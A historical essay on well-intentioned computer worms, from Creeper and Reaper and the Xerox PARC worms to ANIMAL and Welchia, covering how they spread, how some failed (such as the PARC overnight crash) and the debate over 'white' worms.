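# Well-intentioned computer worms and the harm they did, from Xerox PARC to Welchia

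## What a computer worm is, and what counts as a good intention

A computer worm is a self-contained program that spreads from computer to computer over a network by copying itself. People usually associate worms with sabotage or crime, but from the early 1970s onward, programmers also wrote self-spreading programs to put idle computers to work, to show that a program could move between computers, or to clean up machines that another program had infected. Several of these programs caused serious trouble, though at least one caused none.

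In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading among Windows computers. The US Navy's internal network escaped it because the Navy had updated its antivirus software in time. Then another worm, Welchia, got in. It removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Blaster used, but it also nearly stopped web service on 50,000 Navy PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Cases like this raise the question of how much control someone with good intentions has over a program that copies itself.

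### The basic terms

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the Purdue computer scientist Spafford restated his 1989 definitions. A worm is a program that can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when someone runs one of them. Welchia was a worm, while Cruncher, a family of programs for MS-DOS computers, was a virus. Cruncher attached itself to program files and compressed them, supposedly as a service to the user.

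Neither definition mentions purpose. The US government's definition, which IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces, doesn't mention it either, and an industrial standard on the same page adds only that a worm may consume computer resources destructively. The antivirus researcher Bontchev states explicitly in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* that a virus need not be malicious and that a program can be malicious without being a virus.

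Everyday usage has been looser. Spafford recalls that after a worm disrupted the Internet in 1988, some people preferred to call it a virus because it was destructive and they thought of worms as harmless. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) called Welchia a virus, "albeit a supposedly 'good' one". Spafford considered Blaster closer to a Trojan horse (a harmful program that a user has to start) because he believed it had to be run manually. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (Nachi is another name for Welchia) describes Blaster and Welchia as exploiting the same Windows flaw, so "worm" is the better word for Blaster as well.

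A few more terms come up in almost every case:

- A host is a computer on which a copy of the program runs or could run. Any Navy PC that still had the Windows flaw was a possible host for Welchia.
- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider run code on a computer without permission. Blaster and Welchia both used one in the part of Windows that handles remote procedure calls, which are requests from one computer to run a routine on another.
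- A patch is a software change that closes a vulnerability. Microsoft had offered one for that flaw about a month before Welchia reached the Navy.
- Scanning means sending messages to many network addresses to find computers to spread to. Cheese, a worm of May 2001, scanned for machines with a particular network port open, as Lee (2001), in *Cheese Worm*, reported to a security mailing list.
- A ping is a short network message that asks whether a computer is there. Welchia sent pings in such numbers that SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* recorded the rise while its staff were still working out the cause.
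- A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, left open for later use. An earlier worm, Lion, had left one on Linux servers, and Cheese came in through it, according to Hall (2001), in *Cheese the Friendly Worm On the Loose*.

### Moving, copying and entering without permission

A worm's "spreading" covers three abilities: moving to another computer, making a copy there, and getting in without permission. A program can have one of these abilities without the others.

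Bob Thomas wrote Creeper at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman in 1971. At first, it moved between machines without copying itself. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how it would start to print a file, stop, transfer itself to another machine and continue there, occupying one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself. Both versions relied on a system for receiving travelling programs rather than breaking into machines. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson recalled that the firm had needed permission from the other machines' operators to install this system.

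The worms that Shoch and Hupp built at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) also had permission to copy themselves, and did so routinely. Each worm was a computation spread over several machines, and Shoch and Hupp called the part on any one machine a segment. To spread to another machine, a segment sent it a message asking whether it was idle. If the machine replied that it was, the segment asked it to restart over the network and load the worm's program. The machines were designed so that nobody could take control of a running computer from the network unless it was running software that accepted the request.

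Specialists have also confused moving with copying. In *White worms don't work* (2006), Weaver and Ellis describe the PARC model as "mobile without duplication", but Shoch and Hupp state that a new segment was generally a copy of the program already running. The mistake is easy to make because the worm as a whole seems to travel when copies start on some machines and end on others.

Copying is not unusual in itself either. Bontchev argues that the formal definition of a virus by Fred Cohen, a pioneer of virus research, is far too broad. Under it, a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable code) counts as a virus when it compiles its own source, and so does the ordinary DISKCOPY command when it copies the disk it is stored on. A worm differs from these programs in that nobody has to start each new copy.

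Entering a computer without permission is also different from copying a program. The 1988 program now known as the Morris worm, after its author, Robert Morris, exploited flaws in common utility programs, guessed passwords and used logins that machines accepted from one another without a password. A human intruder can use all of these methods to enter a machine without copying anything.

The abilities carry different risks. A faulty program that only moves can disrupt only one machine at a time, while one that copies itself also copies the fault. If it also enters uninvited, it runs on computers whose owners have not prepared for it and may not know it is there. Weaver and Ellis, who made the best-known argument against well-meant worms, assume throughout that the worm gets in by exploiting a vulnerability. They reason that where owners have agreed to install receiving software, an administrator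 can use it to distribute patches centrally (patch management) and needs no worm. Their argument therefore mostly does not apply to Creeper and the PARC worms, which ran by agreement on machines set up to receive them.

### Useful work, demonstration and repair

Good intentions come in different kinds too, and they ask different things of the people whose machines are involved.

Some authors wanted their programs to do useful work. One PARC worm served as an alarm clock that telephoned users at the hour they chose, and it kept its list of calls on several machines so that the calls would still go out if one failed. Cruncher's compression was meant to save disk space. Mark Ludwig, who wrote books on virus writing, published a virus that encrypted the disks it infected to keep their contents private. Cohen proposed a "maintenance" program that would spread through a network and delete temporary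 files.

Others wanted to demonstrate or measure something. Tomlinson told OSNews that Creeper "moved because it could", not because moving brought any advantage. The simplest PARC worm only kept itself running while its authors tested the mechanism. Another loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines and measured the error rates between pairs of them. That was also a useful job, so the categories overlap. The Morris worm is harder to classify. Bontchev says it was not designed to be destructive, but that is weaker evidence of good intentions than a wish to help would be.

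Repair is the most demanding kind of good intention, because the author of a repairing worm assumes that the owner of a distant machine wants it fixed immediately and in the way the worm fixes it. For that reason, Weaver and Ellis use the term "white" worm instead of "good" worm. They define it as any worm released with allegedly benign intent, and they point out that the owner of a targeted machine may see no benefit in what the worm does.

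The Navy had sound reasons not to welcome Welchia. It already had Microsoft's patch but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems, and it was preparing to install it the week Welchia arrived. In hindsight the delay was a mistake, as a Navy officer more or less conceded to Route Fifty, but the decision was still the Navy's to make. When Bontchev collected objections to "beneficial" viruses from an online forum in the 1990s, he found the same feeling among users, who sometimes felt that a virus writer was claiming to know better than they did what software belonged on their machines.

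### What authors meant, what they said, and what others inferred

The word "allegedly" in Weaver and Ellis's definition matters because people can seldom check an author's intention directly. They usually have to infer it from the code's behaviour and the author's statement, if there is one.

Even a frank author can leave the motive unclear. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, a program that travelled the same network and removed copies of Creeper. He gave two explanations for it in one interview. He said that a copying program with a bug might jump from site to site for ever, and that this possibility led to Reaper. Asked directly about his motive, he said it was purely the satisfaction of having done it. Both can be true, but a historian who had only one of the answers would classify Reaper too confidently.

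There is less evidence of intent when the author is anonymous. Whoever wrote Cheese left a comment in the code saying it was written "to try and do some good", and the behaviour Lee reported is consistent with that, since Cheese deleted the entries through which Lion had given outsiders control. But such a claim can be insincere. Bontchev suspected as much of Cruncher, because its author had released many other viruses with no useful function. He judged the compression feature to be an attempt to pass off virus writing as legitimate research.

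F-Secure, an antivirus company, found a line of text in Welchia's code that never appears on screen. In it, the author expresses love for a wife and baby, says the worm will remove itself in 2004, and includes the word "sorry". The worm did stop working once a computer's clock reached 2004. The text doesn't explain why the author released the worm.

Observers inferred the motive behind Welchia themselves, and they disagreed. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* recounts that people at first took Welchia for a good worm because it seemed designed to clean up after Blaster. Weaver and Ellis read the same behaviour as self-interest, arguing that attackers commonly close the vulnerability they used in order to keep rivals out, and that Blaster was a rival that made its hosts unstable. They add that Welchia opened a backdoor. In August 2003, however, David Perry of the security company Trend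 Micro had told IT World Canada that there was no evidence of the worm installing Trojan horses or spyware. A backdoor is not quite the same thing as either, so the two statements may be compatible. Nobody disputes that the code removed Blaster, but what its author hoped to gain is still a guess.

### The main cases

The purposes in the table are those that the authors stated or that the named writers attributed to them.

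| Program | Year | Purpose | How it got in | Permission | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeper | 1971 | Demonstrate a program that moves | System built to receive such programs | Yes | No harm | OSNews |
| Reaper | Early 1970s | Remove copies of Creeper | Same system | Yes | No harm reported | OSNews |
| PARC worms | Late 1970s | Useful work, tests | Restart request to idle machines | Yes | About 100 machines crashed one night; later worms ran well | Shoch and Hupp |
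| Morris worm | 1988 | Unclear; not meant to destroy | Software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted logins | No | 3,000–6,000 machines affected, 5–10% of the Internet | Spafford |
| Cohen's maintenance program | 1991 | Delete temporary files | Only where an administrator had placed an invitation file | Yes | No gain over ordinary scheduled programs | Bontchev |
| Cruncher | By the mid-1990s | Compress program files | Attached to programs | Prompt before installing | Some compressed programs stopped working | Bontchev |
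| Ludwig's disk encryptor | By the mid-1990s | Keep data private | Infected disks | Prompt, reportedly not always obeyed | Antivirus repair could make a disk inaccessible | Bontchev |
| Cheese | 2001 | Remove Lion's backdoor | Through that backdoor | No | Backdoors removed; heavy scanning | Hall |
| Welchia | 2003 | Remove Blaster, install a patch | Two vulnerabilities in Microsoft software | No | Large networks clogged | Microsoft, Route Fifty |

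Not all of these programs did harm. When an interviewer asked Tomlinson whether Creeper had ever caused unintended problems, he said no. It could have reached at most 28 machines, its authors ran it only a few times, and the operators of the other machines were collaborators in the project.

Permission alone does not explain which worms caused harm. The three programs that entered without it all caused trouble, or at least a great deal of unwanted traffic. But the PARC worms had willing users, a useful purpose and authors on the premises, and one of them still crashed about 100 computers overnight.

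## Programs that move and programs that copy: Creeper and Reaper

Creeper came out of a project by Bob Thomas's group at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) to pool the computing power and storage of several computers. In the early 1970s, the ARPANET, the US research network that preceded the Internet, connected these computers, but they otherwise ran independently. They all used TENEX, an operating system that BBN had written for the PDP-10 computer.

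### RSEXEC and the moving Creeper

The group called its system RSEXEC, short for Resource Sharing Executive. *A Resource Sharing Executive for the ARPANET* (Thomas, 1973) described it mainly from the user's side. A user could delete a file by name without knowing which machine held it, or find out which machine a colleague was using and start a typed conversation. The group also wanted users to be able to keep working on another machine when one TENEX machine was down.

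In the interview that OSnews published, Ray Tomlinson recalled that programs were also meant to move between computers. A program might run better on the West Coast, where it was still early morning, than on a busy computer in the East. Or it might move to the machine that held the data, so that the data didn't all have to be sent to the user. A program could package itself with its data and send the package to RSEXEC on another computer. RSEXEC then unpacked the program and started it.

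Creeper demonstrated that a running program could move between machines. It started printing a file on one machine, then stopped. According to Shoch and Hupp, it then found another TENEX machine, opened a connection to it and transferred itself there along with its files and other external state. It resumed printing on the new machine.

Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, adds that Creeper removed itself from each machine as it left, and notes that some people call such a program a "rabbit". Tomlinson and Kopriva both call Creeper a worm, although strictly speaking it was not yet one, because it didn't multiply.

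Creeper was technically interesting because it took its files and state with it when it moved. A program that is halfway through a task depends on things outside its own code, such as the files it has open. In *Natural Communication with Computers*, their final report to the agency that funded the work, Sutherland and Thomas (1974) wrote that Creeper had shown that a running program could take these things along without disturbing its task. The group then used the technique in McROSS, an air traffic simulation in which each computer handled one part of the airspace and passed aircraft on to the others. The simulator for a whole region could now move to another machine. It paused during the move and had to reconnect with the other parts afterwards, but according to Shoch and Hupp the simulation lost none of its functions.

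By 1974 Sutherland and Thomas considered the mechanics of moving a job fairly simple. They still wanted to know when a job should move, and how to weigh the overhead of moving it against letting it finish where it was.

Creeper also raised a problem of permission. A person logs in with a password, but a program arriving from another machine has nobody at the keyboard, and storing passwords for programs to use puts the passwords at risk. Sutherland and Thomas suggested having a trusted process accompany each user's job and vouch for it to other machines, but they had not yet worked out the details. Creeper's permission therefore seems to have come mostly from BBN's agreement with the operators.

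### What copying changes

A moving program is easy to stop in one respect, because only one instance of it exists. If a fault had kept Creeper moving forever, an operator could have ended it by stopping it on the machine where it was running.

Tomlinson's version sometimes left the original running and started a copy on another computer. He no longer recalled exactly why copying had interested him, but he thought he had imagined a kind of data analysis. A program that was working through one data set and found signs of a second on another computer could send a copy to deal with the second while it continued with the first. Each copy would end when it finished its own analysis, so nobody would have to stop the copies manually.

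This works only if every copy can detect when its work is done. Tomlinson gave the example of a copy that doesn't detect that it has already visited a data set. Data sets can point to one another in a circle, so the program might keep jumping and copying forever.

This fault is much worse in a program that copies itself than in one that only moves. Suppose every data set points to two others, and each copy sends out two new copies before it ends. One program becomes two after the first round, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. A moving program with the same fault would keep revisiting the same data sets, but there would still be only one of it.

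Giving each copy a list of the data sets already visited ensures that the process ends, because no line of descent can visit the same place twice, but the process may never end if the lists fail. Even when the lists work, several copies may do the same work. A new copy can inherit its parent's list, but the two lists then grow separately. If parent and copy both reach a third data set, each will treat it as new unless they can exchange records of their visits.

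Copying also makes a program harder to stop. Ending one copy leaves the others running, and a single faulty copy that remains can start spreading again.

### Reaper and its own stopping problem

Tomlinson's answer was Reaper, which logged out any copies of Creeper it found. Reaper also had to stop once its job was finished. Tomlinson thought detecting that point was easy in this case, because the program could keep a list of the hosts it had visited, and with only "28 or so" it could visit them all unless the network had become disconnected.

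Even when the network is working, a list of visited hosts doesn't quite guarantee that every copy of Creeper is gone. While Reaper is checking the tenth machine, a copy of Creeper could jump from the twentieth to the third, which Reaper has already cleared. A second round of visits would probably catch it. Tomlinson didn't say whether Reaper made one, but it hardly mattered on a network this small with cooperative operators.

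Tomlinson describes Reaper as moving from machine to machine, as do Shoch and Hupp, and none of them mentions it copying itself. If it didn't, there was only one Reaper, and nobody needed another program to remove it. Later anti-worms did copy themselves, so their creators had to stop both the original worm and the anti-worm. Kopriva calls Reaper almost certainly the first "nematode", a worm or virus that removes another one. Reaper did remove Creeper, but it may not have been a worm or virus itself if it didn't copy itself.

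Tomlinson's figure of 28 for the ARPANET sites running TENEX at the time also looks wrong, at least for 1971. Sutherland and Thomas reported that the network had four TENEX hosts when their project began in July 1971, and Thomas counted nine among its 45 hosts in January 1973. Tomlinson either was thinking of a later year or misremembered the number. His argument is stronger with the lower counts, because Reaper would have had even fewer places to check.

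### The outbreak that probably never happened

The popular story is more dramatic. A. K. Dewdney told it in *Scientific American* in the 1980s, in a passage that Coding Horror's *Core War* reproduces. In this version, Creeper multiplied until it crowded out more useful programs and data, and somebody had to release Reaper, a second self-copying program, to destroy it. Dewdney suspected that the tale combined two other programs, a Bell Labs game called Darwin and the worm from Xerox PARC. He was right to doubt the story, but Creeper did exist. Parts of the story persist. The security company CloudSEK's *Creeper Virus* accepts that Creeper did no damage but still refers to "infected" computers and calls Reaper the first antivirus program.

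Tomlinson rejected the word "infected" and compared Creeper to an allergy test rather than a common cold. He remembered only a few runs, which makes an outbreak very unlikely. Most were on BBN's own machines for debugging, followed by a couple to check that it worked more widely and a couple for the demonstration.

Kopriva points out that whether Reaper was an antivirus program depends partly on the definition, because neither version of Creeper was malicious. Tomlinson had written the copying version himself, so Reaper wasn't an emergency response to an attack.

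The evidence is best for the moving Creeper, which Thomas's own project described in 1974, within a few years of the event. That description mentions neither the copying version nor Reaper. The main sources for those two programs are Shoch and Hupp's 1982 summary and a 2014 interview with Tomlinson. Shoch and Hupp pieced their summary together with help from friends in the ARPANET community and warned that it was probably not complete or fully accurate. Tomlinson was speaking more than forty years afterwards and had kept no code that anyone could check.

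Still, the two accounts agree on the main points, and Tomlinson had no obvious reason to play the episode down. He volunteered that a copying program could run for ever. The evidence that both programs existed is fairly strong, but the claim that they caused no trouble rests largely on his word. Details such as how Reaper detected that it had finished are less certain still.

### ANIMAL, a copying program outside the laboratory

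BBN also had the more ordinary problem of getting new software to every site. Sutherland and Thomas complained that distributing a new release of RSEXEC over the network typically took several days, because people still did most of the work by hand. They proposed that a program at the source send each release to programs at the other sites, which would install it, so the software would not need to copy itself.

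In January 1975 John Walker, a programmer at a large American engineering company, chose the other solution, as he recounts in *The Animal Episode*. He had written a version of ANIMAL, a game in which the computer asks questions to work out which animal the player is thinking of. Users of other UNIVAC mainframes kept asking for it, and he had to write and post a magnetic tape for each request. To avoid this, he wrote PERVADE, a routine that any program could call.

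While somebody played ANIMAL, PERVADE ran alongside it and checked every directory the player had access to. If a directory had no copy of the game, or an older one, PERVADE put the current version there. It was written to avoid overwriting an unrelated program with the same name. Other people also used some of those directories, and they spread the game further when they ran it. Eventually a user with special privileges would play, and PERVADE would copy the game into the system library, where everyone could find it. Within days, the game was in every directory on a machine with hundreds of users.

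PERVADE's check avoided the failure in Tomlinson's example. A copy of the game in a directory showed that PERVADE had already been there, so later copies didn't need to keep a list or communicate with the others. New versions replaced old ones, so a directory never held more than one copy and the disks didn't fill up.

But the check limited only the number of copies in each directory, not the number of computers the game could reach. Users regularly exchanged tapes with other sites, and about a week after Walker released the game in San Francisco, it was well established on another company machine near Washington, DC. Within a month or so it was at many UNIVAC installations. Several people told Walker that it had turned up on the manufacturer's software tapes, though he never confirmed this.

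People chose to play ANIMAL but had not agreed to distribute it. PERVADE broke no access rules, because it used only the player's own access rights. Walker later described the method as a classic Trojan horse attack. He had hoped managers would think about what a malicious program could have done in the same way, but almost all were simply amused.

Walker's precautions did not prevent one side effect. On a UNIVAC system, a user who typed only the name of a directory started the program most recently added to it. The site near Washington ran some of its engineering software this way. After PERVADE had copied ANIMAL into the directories, ANIMAL was often the most recent addition, and an engineer who wanted to run a thermal design program might be asked to think of an animal instead. Walker's checks had kept PERVADE from damaging any files, but this site also relied on the order in which programs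 were added.

Walker's colleagues discussed releasing a second program that would replace every copy of the ANIMAL game with itself and then delete itself on a set date. Walker objected that they could never be sure of replacing every copy, especially since sites kept archive tapes for decades, and that one surviving copy would be enough to restart the spread. This made ANIMAL harder to remove than Creeper, because Reaper had a short list of machines to check and nobody had a list of the tapes.

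Dewdney's column nevertheless printed a story in 1985 in which such a program had purged ANIMAL, and Walker wrote in to correct it. By 1990 a book had set the events at Dartmouth College, with the game filling up the system's disk space. In both versions, as in the popular story of Creeper, a second copying program solves the problem. Walker's account is biased because he wrote the program, particularly about how little anyone minded, but he wrote it down after ten years rather than forty, and he enclosed PERVADE's source code and an account from the time.

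An unrelated change to the operating system ended the copying. In 1976 Univac released a version that stored its file tables in a different format. PERVADE found no directory in the new tables that met its conditions, so it made no copies and left ANIMAL to run as an ordinary game. Walker's caution helped, since a less careful routine might have misread the tables and overwritten somebody's files. But he had not planned the ending, and Univac had designed the change before he wrote PERVADE. A programmer could easily have adapted the routine to the new system, but Walker no longer worked with UNIVAC machines by then, and nobody else did so.

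## Keeping the number of copies steady: the Xerox PARC worms

Unlike Walker's ANIMAL game, the worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp built at Xerox PARC had a limit on how many computers they could occupy. Each segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy, and the worm looked for another machine only when it had fewer. The main difficulty was keeping the worm at that size while machines crashed, users came back to their desks and messages went missing.

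The name comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program runs loose in a computer network. Nobody can kill it while the network exists, because if someone disables one segment, the others restore it from a duplicate stored elsewhere. Shoch and Hupp wrote that such an all-powerful program might seem disturbing but was well beyond what anyone could then build. Their own worms also replaced lost segments. The novel probably didn't give them the idea, since they credit a colleague, S. Weyer, with pointing out its relevance when they were first experimenting. Cox (2008), in *Worms and Distributed Computations*, also thinks the ideas probably predate the book.

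The worms grew out of Shoch and Hupp's measurements of the performance of PARC's local network, which required running test programs on many machines at once. According to the blog Science Fables, Shoch was writing a doctoral thesis on the network's traffic, wanted about 100 machines to send data simultaneously, and devised the worm to avoid loading the test program into each one by hand. This account is plausible, but its details may be unreliable because the post is an unsigned rewording of a newspaper commentary that Linux Today excerpted in its item *LA Times*.

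The blog dates the worm to 1978, but *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) puts the programs at around 1979–1980. They can't be much later, because Shoch and Hupp had a first report, *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980), ready by May 1980. The better-known version of the report appeared in March 1982, which is probably why some writers date the worms to that year.

### A building full of idle computers

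PARC had over 100 Altos, personal computers it had designed. The Ethernet, a local network PARC had also invented, connected them to one another and to shared machines that stored files, printed documents and supplied startup programs.

Many Altos stood idle for long periods, especially at night. Cox explains that an Alto had enough memory for only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. The machine then ran a memory test. Memory chips were unreliable then, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), the test sent a message over the network giving the exact position of any faulty chip. One researcher learned of this only when a repairman came to fix an Alto that had seemed to be working fine. So before the worms, PARC's Altos were already running a program nobody had started by hand and reporting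 the results over the network.

Shoch and Hupp thought of the idle machines as a single computer with 100 processors. They had once described a program, modelled on the science-fiction film *The Blob*, that would spread through the building's machines at night, retreat to one or two of them in the morning with its partial results, and spread again the next evening. A colleague called programs of this kind "vampire programs".

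### How a worm found and replaced its segments

Somebody started the first segment on one machine in the ordinary way. The worm then added each further machine by the same procedure:

1. The segment sent a short message to another machine, asking whether it was idle. It began with its own machine's network number and worked upwards through the addresses.
2. If the other machine was running the memory test, the test program answered yes.
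3. The segment asked the machine to restart over the network and to fetch its program from the segment, not from the usual server.
4. The machine requested the program in the standard way, and the segment sent a copy of the program it was running itself.
5. The new segment ran a short startup routine, which set details that differed between machines, such as the machine's own network number.

The new segment then looked for the next machine by trying successive addresses until one accepted. On a plot of the network's traffic, the segments' searches formed a staircase. Shoch and Hupp chose not to have segments broadcast the query to every machine at once, because several worms might be competing for the same idle machines and they wanted to limit the confusion.

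Sending a copy of the running program was convenient because the copy could include the worm's current data. It also meant that each new segment was copied from an earlier one, not from a master copy kept somewhere safe.

Once the worm had all its segments, each one kept a list of the others and regularly sent them its status. If a machine sent nothing for too long, the others treated it as dead and removed it from their lists. They then chose one machine to look for a replacement. Network routers used a similar method to detect that a neighbour had disappeared.

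Users could take back their machines at any time by restarting them, and the worm treated this like any other loss. When a segment finished with a machine, it reloaded the memory test so that the machine was available for later use.

As a worm grew, its segments had to send far more messages to stay in contact. The Ethernet of the time had no direct way to send one message to a chosen group, so each segment sent a separate copy to every other segment. A worm with *n* segments therefore needed *n*(*n* − 1) messages for each update. This was easily manageable for three or four segments, which needed 6 and 12 messages, but a hundred segments would have needed 9,900.

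Many of the worms had only three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of one machine. When a task needed more, Shoch and Hupp could use a set of small cooperating worms instead of one large one. Thirty-three worms of three segments each would occupy 99 machines and exchange 198 status messages per update, not counting any needed to coordinate the worms, while a single 99-segment worm would exchange 9,702. They also considered setting aside an unused network number as a shared address for all the segments of a worm. That would have saved messages, but it would have required advance coordination and a separate number for each worm.

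### What protected the users

The worms depended on the goodwill of many people besides their authors. Shoch and Hupp say that users needed some confidence in the judgement of anyone whose programs might enter their machines.

An Alto restarted over the network only if the program it was running accepted the request. The memory test was written to accept it, but a worm could not take over an Alto that somebody was using.

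The other protection was to leave the disk driver, the code needed to operate the disk, out of every worm program. A user might go home and leave a disk spinning in the drive, and writing on that disk would have been, in Shoch and Hupp's words, "a profoundly antisocial act". Omitting the driver was safer than including it with a rule against writing to the disk, because a programming mistake could easily break the rule but was very unlikely to supply a missing driver. Shoch and Hupp knew of no case in which a worm had tried to write on a local disk. The omission protected only the disks in users' own machines, because worms could still reach files on the shared servers.

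Both protections had limits. The memory test, not the user, sent the reply "yes, I am idle", so the user's permission was general and given in advance. The Alto's check controlled only whether a worm could start on a machine, not what the program did afterwards.

### Five applications

Shoch and Hupp built the simplest worm first and called it the Existential worm because it did nothing except stay alive. Users reclaimed their machines too rarely to test the replacement procedure properly, so each segment also had a timer that ended it after a random interval, which forced the worm to keep finding new machines.

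The Billboard worm displayed a picture on screens throughout the building and was used to greet people in the morning with a cartoon of the day. In one version each segment carried the picture, and in another each new segment fetched it from a file server.

The alarm clock that telephoned its users was the first application whose segments had to share changing information. The segment that accepted a request passed it to the others. Before making a call, a segment notified the others, and afterwards it sent them a message to delete the entry from their lists. Shoch and Hupp did not claim that this would keep the lists consistent in every circumstance.

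For computer animation, a control machine outside the worm held a three-dimensional model and sent each segment the positions of the objects in one frame. The segments did the slow work of removing hidden lines and adding shading, then returned the finished frames. An initial worm launched several three-segment worms, and together these collected machines faster than a single large worm could. The test scenes included a walk through a cave.

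The last application returned to the original chore by testing error rates between pairs of machines. A worm with only three segments loaded the test program onto every available Alto. Shoch and Hupp switched off the worm's replacement procedure during the test so that it wouldn't affect the results.

If 120 machines tried to reload the memory test at once when this test ended, they could overwhelm the server that supplied it, and the Altos did not always recover from a failed attempt. Each machine therefore waited a roughly random time before restarting.

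### The overnight failure

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines. It ran no application and was only testing the control mechanism. When they returned in the morning, dozens of Altos had apparently crashed.

If somebody restarted the memory test on a crashed machine, the test ran briefly before the worm took the machine over again. The worm's program loaded, started and promptly crashed, so the worm was still a segment short and kept searching. Science Fables adds that people were not alarmed at first, because Altos often crashed, and that a working machine would crash again if its user stepped away for even a few minutes.

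Some segments were evidently still running, but nobody could tell where. The building was large, and some of the machines that might have been running them were in rooms that were locked that morning. Shoch and Hupp began to imagine a scene from Brunner's novel, with people running around the building trying to stop the worm before it moved on.

The researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in a stop command. They used a separate control program to send every running worm a message to stop, whatever else it was doing. All worm activity stopped, including in the locked rooms.

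The command could not revive the Altos that had already crashed. They were running no program, so they could not receive messages or restart through the network, and somebody had to go to each one in person. Shoch and Hupp were left with 100 dead machines around the building. They report no lost work, and there may well have been none, since the worm took only idle machines and could not write to their disks.

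They never established the cause. They speculated that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its startup routine no longer worked and the worm could not add a healthy segment. But a copy that arrived with a broken startup routine should have crashed at once and spread no further. The damage may instead have occurred in the memory of a segment that had already started. That segment no longer needed its startup routine and could have kept running normally, while every copy it sent out crashed. The Alto's unreliable memory chips make this believable, but it is also a guess.

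Bontchev criticizes the worms for having no way to verify their own integrity when they copied themselves. Checking each copy against a known good version might have stopped a corrupted program from spreading, but it would not have helped if the fault lay in the original code.

The worm's limit on its own size didn't prevent the failure either, and in a sense it kept the failure going. Suppose a worm is meant to have three segments and has lost one. The remaining two load the program onto another machine, which crashes and never reports. The worm still has two segments, so it tries the next machine. After 60 attempts, it has crashed 60 machines but never exceeded its limit, because the limit applies only to running segments and it still has two. A rule that made the worm give up after five failed replacements would have left about five crashed machines.

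### How a worm could grow by mistake

Shoch and Hupp also had trouble controlling the number of running segments. They admitted that they didn't fully understand why some worms suddenly grew, but they identified several possible causes. In each, a segment treated another as dead when the two had only lost contact.

The simplest difficulty was deciding how long to wait for a segment to respond before replacing it. The PARC researchers described some worms as "high strung". These might replace a segment after a single lost message, and if the old segment was still running, the worm had to remove the extra one. Other worms reacted so slowly that they always had too few segments, and some died out because they did not rebuild in time.

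No waiting time is ideal, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one status message in 100 gets lost, and a segment gives up on another after one missing report. A worm with four segments sends 12 messages per update, so it will have at least one false alarm in about 11% of updates. A worm with 100 segments will lose about 99 messages per update. Waiting for three missing reports in a row reduces the chance that a given segment wrongly gives up on another to one in a million, if the losses are independent. But the worm then takes three times as long to notice a dead segment.

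Waiting longer does not help with a lasting fault, such as a link that works in only one direction. Suppose machine A can receive messages from machine B, but B receives nothing from A. A takes no action because B's reports keep arriving, while B treats A as lost and recruits machine C. The two-segment worm now occupies three machines, and its segments have different membership lists.

A temporary split in the network could double a worm. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of an Ethernet cable, with a repeater (a device that passes signals from one length of cable to the next) in the middle:

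| Stage | Left side | Right side | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | A | B | 2 |
| Someone disconnects the repeater | A hears nothing from B | B hears nothing from A | 2 |
| Each segment finds a new partner | A and C | B and D | 4 |
| Someone reconnects the repeater | A and C | B and D | 4 |

Every segment has followed its instructions, and each of the two resulting worms is the right size. When the connection returns, nothing obvious would make either worm shrink.

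The same reasoning applies to larger worms, however uneven the split. If a worm of ten segments loses contact with one of them, the remaining nine add one machine and the isolated segment adds nine, for a total of 20 machines. A split into three parts would produce three full worms if each part had enough idle machines. A worm spread over several networks could also divide this way if the gateway between them failed temporarily.

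A second break at the same repeater would not immediately double the worms again, because each worm is now entirely on one side. But as segments ended and new ones started elsewhere, both worms could spread to both sides, and the next break could then produce four worms.

### The remedies

Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully before acting on it. For example, A could discover the one-way link if B's reports listed the segments that B could hear.

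They also changed the program so that a segment that kept failing to receive reports from the others shut itself down, instead of treating the others as dead. This is sensible when one machine has a faulty connection. In a ten-segment worm, the isolated segment would shut down and the other nine would replace it, leaving ten segments instead of 20.

The rule is less clearly right for an even split. In a two-segment worm, each segment would stop hearing from its only partner, and if both shut down, the worm would disappear. If four segments were divided into pairs, each would still hear from one other and might not shut down. Shoch and Hupp don't say how their worms handled these cases. An occasional disappearance would hardly matter for the cartoon of the day, but people relying on the alarm clock would not be woken.

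Their other remedy was a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the local network and could automatically restrict the size of a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond certain limits. The watcher did not rely on the segments' own lists, which were what went wrong when a worm grew by mistake. After a split network was reconnected, a watcher could detect that four machines were running worms where there should have been two.

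The watcher also logged changes in each segment, and Shoch and Hupp found the log invaluable for working out what had gone wrong and when. If only a few segments were running at any one time during the overnight failure, a size limit alone might not have caught it, but a log would have shown new segments repeatedly starting and vanishing.

These measures seem to have worked. Shoch and Hupp report that after the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until somebody deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks and one for more than a month. This is their own assessment, but it is easier to believe because they were frank about the night the work failed. Conditions were also favourable, with similar machines on a network they knew well and colleagues who tolerated the experiment.

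### What later accounts got wrong

Bontchev instead writes that worms left running overnight "often" got out of control and crashed machines across the network, which forced the two researchers to stop. The 1982 paper does mention other unstable worms, but it describes only one night of mass crashes, early in the experiments. The long, successful runs came later. Science Fables also says that PARC continued to develop the idea.

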